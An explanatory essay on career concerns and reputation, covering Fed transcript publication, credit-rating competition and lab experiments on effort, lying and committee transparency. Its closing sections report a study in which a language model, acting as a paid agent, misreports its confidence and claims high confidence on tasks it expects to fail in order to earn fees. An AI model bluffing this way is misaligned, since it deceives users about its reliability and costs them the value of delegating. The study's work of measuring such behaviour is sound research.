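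Each meeting had two main parts. In the first, members described the economy, usually from notes they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted. Hansen and colleagues expected to see extra preparation mostly in the first part and conformity mostly in the second. They measured what members talked about with an algorithm that groups words into topics by how often they occur together.

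The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
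| Overlap with colleagues' topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have come better prepared and raised a wider range of subjects when describing the economy. In policy discussions, they asked fewer questions, stayed closer to the subjects others raised and disagreed with the chairman slightly less. Publication apparently produced both the extra effort that Holmström's model predicts and the conformity that Prat warned about.

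The evidence for conformity depends on the measure. The increase in overlap during the policy discussion was significant on only one of three measures of overlap. The estimated chance of voicing no dissent comes from a statistical model that Hansen and colleagues trained on Meade's readings of the transcripts. When they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissent in the same comparison, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not significant. The result for the estimated chance was also not significant when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, although its size was similar. The drop in questions and statements is much larger, but a newcomer might also ask fewer questions because she has prepared better.

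Hansen and colleagues also ran the comparison on earlier meetings, as if the rule had changed in October 1990. A sound method should find no effect there, and nearly all of the results were insignificant. However, the estimate for numbers quoted in the discussion of the economy was about +48%, almost the same as for the real change. They attribute this to chance because the estimate was very imprecise. Still, it makes the rise in numbers less convincing evidence of preparation than the rise in time spent on data, for which the false test showed a decrease.

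Staff also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Comparing newcomers with veterans corrects for this only if the editing affected both groups equally. Members might also have moved their real arguments to private conversations before the meeting. Greenspan did meet governors privately, since their offices were in the same buildings, but he had fewer chances to meet privately with the presidents of the regional banks. The main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out, so private meetings with Greenspan are unlikely to explain them.

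The prediction that newcomers respond most may not hold for people whose ability is almost entirely unknown. Hansen and colleagues treat publication as giving outsiders a less noisy measure of each member's performance. In the two-period version of Holmström's model, with β at 0.9, doubling the precision of output raises effort by 0.15 for a manager whose ability employers know with a precision of 1, by 0.07 for a veteran at a precision of 10, and by 0.04 for a complete unknown at a precision of 0.1. The unknown manager responds least because employers were already judging her ability almost entirely by her results. People who reach the committee usually have some public record, so this exception may not matter much here.

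### Did better preparation outweigh conformity?

Extra preparation should make a member's remarks more informative, but conformity should make them less so. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how well the subjects the member raised predicted what others discussed later. Influencing an influential colleague counts for more, similar to how search engines rank web pages.

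After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans'. Depending on the measure, their influence on the whole committee at the next meeting rose by 1% to 6%, and their influence on Greenspan by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. They add that this does not show that monetary policy improved.

The conclusion is plausible, but a newcomer who raises a subject before her colleagues do may not have influenced them. She may have studied the latest data closely and raised issues they were about to discuss anyway. The measure also covers only the subjects that members talked about. If a member kept a good objection to herself, nobody could respond to it, and the data would not show the loss.

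The Bank of England has tried to get the benefit of publicity without encouraging its policymakers to conform. Members of its policy committee debate freely on the first day of their meetings and explain their positions from prepared scripts on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not of the first. This follows the logic of Prat's argument that an institution can gain from hiding some of what its experts do while letting others judge the rest.

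More transcripts are now available for research. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, assembled a new dataset of the committee's meetings from 1966 to 1990. It ends before the rule changed, so researchers cannot use it to check whether the earlier findings hold. But they could use it to measure how much the gap between newcomers and veterans varied in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when members did not expect anyone to publish a record of what each of them had said. If the gap often moved as much then as it did after 1993, the case that publishing the transcripts had an effect would be weaker.

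### A third credit-rating agency

Organisations can have career concerns too. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of companies' ability to repay their debts. Companies pay for their own ratings, so an agency can please a customer by being generous. If it does this too often, it risks losing investors' trust and the future fees that depend on it. A new competitor reduces those future fees, so the agency has less to lose by giving generous ratings. It also gives dissatisfied customers another agency to use.

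The growth of a third agency could therefore test whether reputation keeps ratings honest. If it does, the two older agencies' ratings should rise most in the industries where the newcomer wins the most customers. Their ratings should also become less closely related to the interest rates investors demand on companies' bonds, and worse at predicting which companies will default.

The last two predictions matter because outsiders cannot see what an agency's staff really think of a company. Higher ratings alone could reflect honest optimism or an improvement in the companies. If an agency raised every rating by one step, investors who understood this could subtract the step and lose no information. But when ratings predict default less well, investors cannot recover the lost information with such an adjustment.

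A new agency would not win customers at random, however, and might grow fastest in industries where companies' finances were already changing in ways that would raise their ratings or make defaults harder to predict. Researchers who compared industries could then attribute changes to competition that would have happened anyway.

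## Laboratory experiments with people and with a language model

In a laboratory, the experimenter gives participants private information that field researchers rarely see, and so can detect a lie by comparing what a participant saw with what she reported. The experimenter can also change a single rule, such as how much the evaluator sees, while keeping everything else the same.

### Working to look able

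Koch and colleagues built a small version of Holmström's labour market. Their 84 participants played managers or firms for 12 rounds, in groups of three managers and four firms. In each round, every manager had a new ability between 0 and 19, which she could not see. She chose an effort between 0 and 19, and the firms then bid for her. The firm that hired her earned her ability minus her wage. Her effort was worth nothing to the firm, so her only reason to make any was to look able.

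In half of the groups, firms saw only the sum of a manager's ability and effort. If they paid her one unit more for each extra unit of output, she should have chosen an effort of 12, because the 12th unit cost her 0.91 and the 13th would have cost 1.10. Lower efforts are also possible in equilibrium, depending on what firms would conclude from outputs they did not expect. In the other half, firms saw ability separately, so effort could not make a manager look more able and she should have chosen none.

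Average effort was 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. Managers whose ability was visible did best by choosing zero effort, so mistakes could only raise their average, and some evidently did work by mistake. The difference of about 2.8 is therefore a better measure of career concerns than the 6.96. Effort in the groups with visible ability had fallen to around 3 by the end.

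When ability was hidden, effort fell well short of 12 because firms raised their offers by only about 0.4 for each extra unit of output. Managers differed in how hard they worked, so firms could not subtract the same expected effort from every manager's output. These differences acted like luck in Holmström's model and weakened the reward for effort. Given the wages firms offered, the most profitable effort for managers was 5, and they worked slightly harder than that.

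After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked the firms what ability they would infer from each possible output. The average answers were close to the managers' true abilities. But the most optimistic firm tended to win the bidding and overpay. In the first six rounds, 77% of the accepted offers lost money, compared with 36% in the last six.

### When visible effort builds a different reputation

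Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2003) had found the opposite in an earlier experiment, *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market*. They used the same range of abilities and also predicted an effort of 12 when ability was hidden and zero when it was visible. Their 112 students worked in two periods per round, and employers kept whatever the managers' effort produced. First-period effort averaged 3.54 with hidden ability and 5.60 with visible ability. The version published in 2006 gives almost the same figures.

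Irlenbusch and Sliwka explain this by reciprocity. Managers who received higher wages worked harder, even in the second period, when they had nothing further to gain. Employers therefore had a reason to look for managers who would work harder in return for higher wages. An employer who could see a manager's ability could also work out her effort, so she could use her first-period effort to show that she was that kind of manager. When ability was visible, each extra unit of first-period effort raised a manager's second-period wage by about 0.32, although in theory it should have had no effect.

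The two experiments involve different reputations, one for ability and one for motives. Koch and colleagues ruled out a reputation for motives by making effort worthless to firms and letting managers exert it only before they were hired. In the groups where firms could see managers' ability, effort had no effect on wages.

This explains why visible ability raised effort in one experiment and lowered it in the other, but not why effort was so low in the earlier experiment when ability was hidden, even though managers could hope to look both able and generous. Koch and colleagues suggest that participants there may have settled on a low-effort equilibrium. An employer cannot tell from these experiments whether measuring effort separately would make people work more or less in a real job, where both reputations usually matter.

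### Lying about the colour of a ball

Meloso and colleagues tested reputational cheap talk with balls that have an outer shell and a hidden core. A computer picks one of two urns with equal probability and draws a ball from it. In the informative urn, the shell and the core always have the same colour. In the other urn, the shell's colour gives no information about the core's. A reporter sees the shell and reports "blue" or "orange". An evaluator hears the report, sees the core and estimates the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns that probability in euros, so an estimate of 50% pays 50 cents.

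The urn stands for the reporter's ability, which she does not know. To keep the game simple, the rules let her lie only about an orange shell. The 94 participants played 64 rounds, with a new partner each time.

The share of blue cores was 60% in some rounds and 80% in others. At 60%, a reporter who sees an orange shell is 67% confident that the core is orange, so "orange" is her best report if the evaluator expects honesty. At 80%, she is only 43% confident, and "blue" is the better report. Truthful reporting is therefore one of three equilibria at 60%, while at 80% the only equilibrium is to say "blue" every time.

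Once participants had some experience, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time in the 60% condition and 37% of the time in the 80% condition. Greater uncertainty about the core made people more honest, as the theory predicts. But many reporters told the truth when lying would have earned them more, and about half lied when honesty would have earned them slightly more.

The averages hide large differences between people. About 30% of reporters were mostly truthful in both conditions, perhaps because they disliked lying, and 41% mostly lied in both. Only 15% mostly told the truth at 60% and lied at 80%. Those who mostly lied in both conditions also fit the theory, since always saying "blue" is an equilibrium at 60% too.

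### How a mistake by evaluators rewards honesty

If a reporter says "blue" whatever she sees, her report reveals nothing about her urn, whether it turns out right or wrong. Evaluators were less forgiving of a wrong "blue" at 80% than at 60%, although they should have been more forgiving because reporters lied more often at 80%. The table compares evaluators' average estimates with the estimates Bayes' rule gives for the rate at which reporters actually lied.

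| | Correct "blue" | Wrong "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue: evaluators' estimate | 54% | 35% |
| 60% blue: estimate from Bayes' rule | 57% | 40% |
| 80% blue: evaluators' estimate | 56% | 30% |
| 80% blue: estimate from Bayes' rule | 55% | 44% |

After seeing many correct reports, evaluators seem to have concluded that reporters were honest, but someone who always says "blue" is usually right when 80% of cores are blue. The evaluators' estimates imply that the typical evaluator thought 65% of reporters were honest when 80% of cores were blue, and 50% when 60% were. An evaluator who trusts the report will treat a wrong "blue" as a sign of a bad urn, even though the reporter often saw an orange shell and lied.

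The evaluators' mistake removed about a third of the reward for lying. At 80%, a reporter who hides an orange shell by reporting "blue" has a 43% chance of being found wrong. Given the evaluators' actual estimates, lying still raised her expected rating by about 10 percentage points, but the gain would have been about 15 points if they had judged "blue" reports by Bayes' rule.

In an earlier version of the article, Meloso and colleagues concluded that this bias improves communication. The bias clearly improves the incentive to report honestly, but there is little sign that it changed what people did. Another treatment replaced the human evaluators with computers that applied Bayes' rule and learned from experience how honest reporters were. The computers did not have the bias, yet reporters were truthful about as often as with human evaluators.

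Reporters were more honest only at 60%, and only when the computers took every report at face value. In that case, the share of truthful choices rose from 49% to about 66%. Honesty was clearly in the reporters' interest under those conditions, and they did not have to guess what the evaluator thought of them.

### Committees under observation

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, studied how much of a committee's work outsiders should see. Two members had to work out whether a jar was blue or red. Each member had a 25% chance of being able, and knew whether she was. Able members learned the colour for certain, and the others got a hint that was right 55% of the time. The members took a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The committee chose red only if both voted for it.

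A third participant, the observer, then learned the true colour and estimated the probability that a member was able. Members earned more if the estimate was higher. The 132 students played 20 rounds under one of three rules. Depending on the rule, observers saw only the committee's decision, the decision and each member's vote, or everything, including the chat.

If only the decision is visible, the two members share one reputation and should tell each other all they know. If everything is visible, a weak member should hide that she is weak. Able members never need to change their minds after the straw poll, so changing hers would reveal her weakness. She should therefore vote for her own hint even if her colleague may know better. The committee chooses blue when the votes are split, so it will often be wrong when the jar is red.

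The table shows how often committees were wrong, from the 2016 version of the article.

| Observer sees | Blue jar, predicted | Blue jar, observed | Red jar, predicted | Red jar, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 25% | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| Decision and votes | 25% | 16% | 25% | 46% |
| Everything | 11% | 16% | 56% | 51% |

The predictions were close both when observers saw only the decision and when they saw everything. Open committees made fewer mistakes when the jar was blue, so openness did not make every decision worse. A client who mainly fears an unjustified change might therefore prefer an open committee.

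The prediction failed when observers saw votes but not discussions. Fehrler and Hughes had assumed that members would share as much information as any equilibrium allows. But when each member has her own reputation, an able member gains nothing by helping a weak colleague vote correctly, and correct votes are less impressive if weak members cast them too. Able members lied in 19% of their straw-poll messages when only votes were public, and never when votes were secret. The Federal Reserve's committee published votes but not discussions before 1993, so its members may already have been withholding information before the transcripts became public.

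Even when observers could read everything, weak members were more candid than the theory predicts. In the chat, 51% of the members who claimed to be able were lying. If the claims had carried no information, 75% would have been lies, because only a quarter of members were able. When a colleague claimed to be able and disagreed with them, weak members switched their votes 47% of the time, although in theory they never should. Switching cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average.

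Observers were too generous to members who voted for the wrong colour, giving them a 12% to 15% chance of being able. Able members voted for the true colour almost every time, so a wrong vote was nearly proof that a member was weak. The observers may have wanted to be kind, since their estimates determined the members' pay. The payment rule also guaranteed a fixed sum to any observer who answered 50%, which may have led cautious observers to answer closer to 50%.

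### When reputation should do harm

In the mechanic's game, a good mechanic performs a needless tune-up to avoid looking greedy, and customers stop coming. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested whether a reputation can hurt its owner in this way. They had a long-run player meet a series of short-run players, and varied whether the short-run players could see his past choices. The experiment allowed for both cases in which showing his past choices should help him and cases in which it should harm him.

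Reputation rarely did harm, and it helped less than the theory suggests. Concern for other people was much stronger than concern for reputation when the two conflicted.

In the mechanic's game, if a good mechanic refuses to hurt today's customer to impress tomorrow's, customers have no reason to expect needless tune-ups and may keep hiring him. The experiment suggests that real people's payoffs often include something the model leaves out, though this may not hold for a mechanic whose business is at stake. The result does not show an error in the mathematics, which takes the mechanic's payoffs as given.

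### A game about confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the theory to an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is. In each of two rounds, the user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that is less of a burden than the effort and risk failure. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic ones care only about their fees. A task is more likely to be easy for an able agent. The user knows neither the agent's honesty nor its ability, and she learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

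Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4, and the fee is 1. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of the tasks are easy. For simplicity, all agents are equally able. The user initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is honest.

If she expected even strategic agents to report truthfully, she would believe that every task with a high report was easy. Since 10% of easy tasks fail, she would attribute a failure to bad luck and trust the agent as much as before. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence in a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium in either round. Arghal and colleagues prove this in general.

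In the last round, a strategic agent has no future to protect and always claims high confidence. In the example, the user will then delegate only if she thinks the agent is honest with a probability of at least 50%. How often the agent bluffs in the first round depends on what a failure would do to that belief:

- If strategic agents bluffed on every hard task, a failure would lower the agent's reputation for honesty from 80% to 33%, and it would lose the next fee. A bluff fails 70% of the time, so the agent bluffs on every hard task only if the present fee matters to it more than 70% as much as the next one.
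- If the agent is more patient than that, it bluffs on 43% of hard tasks. A failure then lowers its reputation to exactly 50%, and the user sometimes forgives it. A still more patient agent bluffs just as often, but the user forgives it more often.
- If its reputation starts above 89%, it survives a failure, so even a very patient agent bluffs on every hard task.

An agent may also under-report, by claiming low confidence in an easy task. This can help the agent only if the user treats "low" as at least as good a sign as "high". Honest agents make that difficult, because they always report easy tasks as high. For example, suppose 20 of 100 agents are honest and half of each group's tasks are easy. If the 80 strategic agents report all their easy tasks as low and half of their hard tasks as high, 10 of the 30 high reports come from easy tasks, compared with 40 of the 70 low ones. Strategic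 agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting therefore requires the user to think the agent is probably not honest, and that it always comes with some bluffing on hard tasks.

### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model, which their main text does not name, in the role of the agent. They told it the true probability of success for each task, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgement. They tested 25 combinations of the user's initial beliefs about honesty and ability, each at four levels of patience.

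Averaged over these 100 situations, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete, so it hardly ever under-reported. In 36 of the situations, the user would not have delegated whatever the model reported, and the theory makes no prediction for these. The 56% therefore describes the model's behaviour across the whole set and cannot be compared with a single equilibrium rate.

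A better comparison uses the situations in which the only equilibrium is to bluff every time. The model bluffed about 72% of the time in those situations. When a reputation could not survive a failure, theory predicts a jump in bluffing once the agent becomes impatient enough, and the model showed one. But its bluffing jumped by about as much when the reputation was safe, where the agent should have bluffed every time, however patient it was.

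Arghal and colleagues also asked the model to estimate its earnings from each report. It chose the report with the higher estimate in 95% of cases where the two estimates differed. But its estimates implied that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time, when she was certain to accept it. Where the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected to receive less than half of it. When Arghal and colleagues put the model's estimates of future earnings into the theory's decision rule, the rule reproduced the unexplained jump.

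This suggests that the model reasoned much as the theory assumes, from mistaken beliefs about the user. The evidence is not conclusive, because a language model asked for both a choice and its expected earnings may produce earnings figures that fit the choice.

In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its chance of being right on each one. Outside the game, its average confidence was 10 percentage points above its accuracy. The game's incentives raised that gap to 19 points. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

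### How the bluffing destroyed value

Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm to a hypothetical user, as no real users took part. They put the model's measured reporting rates into the two-round game and calculated what she would earn if she took the reports at face value. They compared this with her earnings with an honest agent and from doing everything herself. With the model, she would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent.

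The example shows how such a loss arises. An honest agent would take the 50 easy tasks out of 100. Each is worth 8 to the user after the fee, instead of the 6 she gets by doing it herself, so she gains 100 in total. Now suppose every agent is strategic and also claims high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, or 28 of them. A trusting user gets only 2 from each of these instead of 6, so she loses 112 on them and ends up 12 worse off than if she had done all the tasks herself.

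A user who knew that the agent bluffs would refuse to delegate, because fewer than 70% of the tasks with high reports would succeed. She would avoid the loss of 112 but also give up the gain of 100 from the easy tasks, since she could not tell which reports were bluffs.

In the full calculation, 71% of the loss was unavoidable in this way. A sophisticated user would therefore still lose about 48% of the possible gains, compared with 68% for a trusting user. These figures depend heavily on what is assumed about the agents. If all the agents were strategic, a trusting user would lose between 36% of the possible gains, if every agent were able, and 562%, if none were.

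### People, the language model and the theory

Both people and the language model lied less than the theory predicts when lying was always the better choice. Human reporters hid 63% of orange shells in the 80% blue condition, and the language model bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks. The games are too different for these percentages to show which was more honest. People and the model also appear to have lied less than predicted for different reasons. Nearly a third of the people were mostly truthful whatever the incentives, while the language model's stated expectations suggest that it bluffed less because it might lose the user.

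That fear may have been less mistaken than it looks. The simulated user applied Bayes' rule exactly and forgave failures whenever the rule allowed, but the human evaluators at 80% blue punished wrong reports much more harshly than the rule justified. If human users treated failed tasks the same way, the language model's reputation would be more fragile than the theory predicts, and some of the model's restraint would make sense.

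In the experiments with people, the theory also predicted evaluators' behavior least accurately. In several experiments, the reporters, managers and committee members responded to incentives in roughly the predicted direction. But firms overpaid, observers were too kind to members who had voted wrongly, and evaluators trusted reporters more when the reporters lied more. A model that assumes a perfectly rational evaluator can therefore get the incentives wrong even if it describes the expert well.

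A reporter earned only about 10 cents by hiding an orange shell at 80% blue, so the experiment cannot show how many people would stay honest if honesty meant losing a promotion. Koch and colleagues gave managers a new ability every round, and Meloso and colleagues changed partners every round, so nobody could build a record. These experiments test how people respond to a single judgement, which is only one step in Holmström's account of effort over a working life.

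Participants may also care less about an ability that the experimenter has assigned to them. A low rating in the ball experiment meant only that a ball had probably come from the wrong urn, whereas a real forecaster may feel that a low rating reflects on her intelligence. The language model's role was also artificial, because an experimenter assigned it, not a business that earned fees. In all the reporting experiments, evaluators rated people instead of choosing between two rivals, so none tests Hörner and Onuchic's finding that such a choice can make the informed speaker honest.
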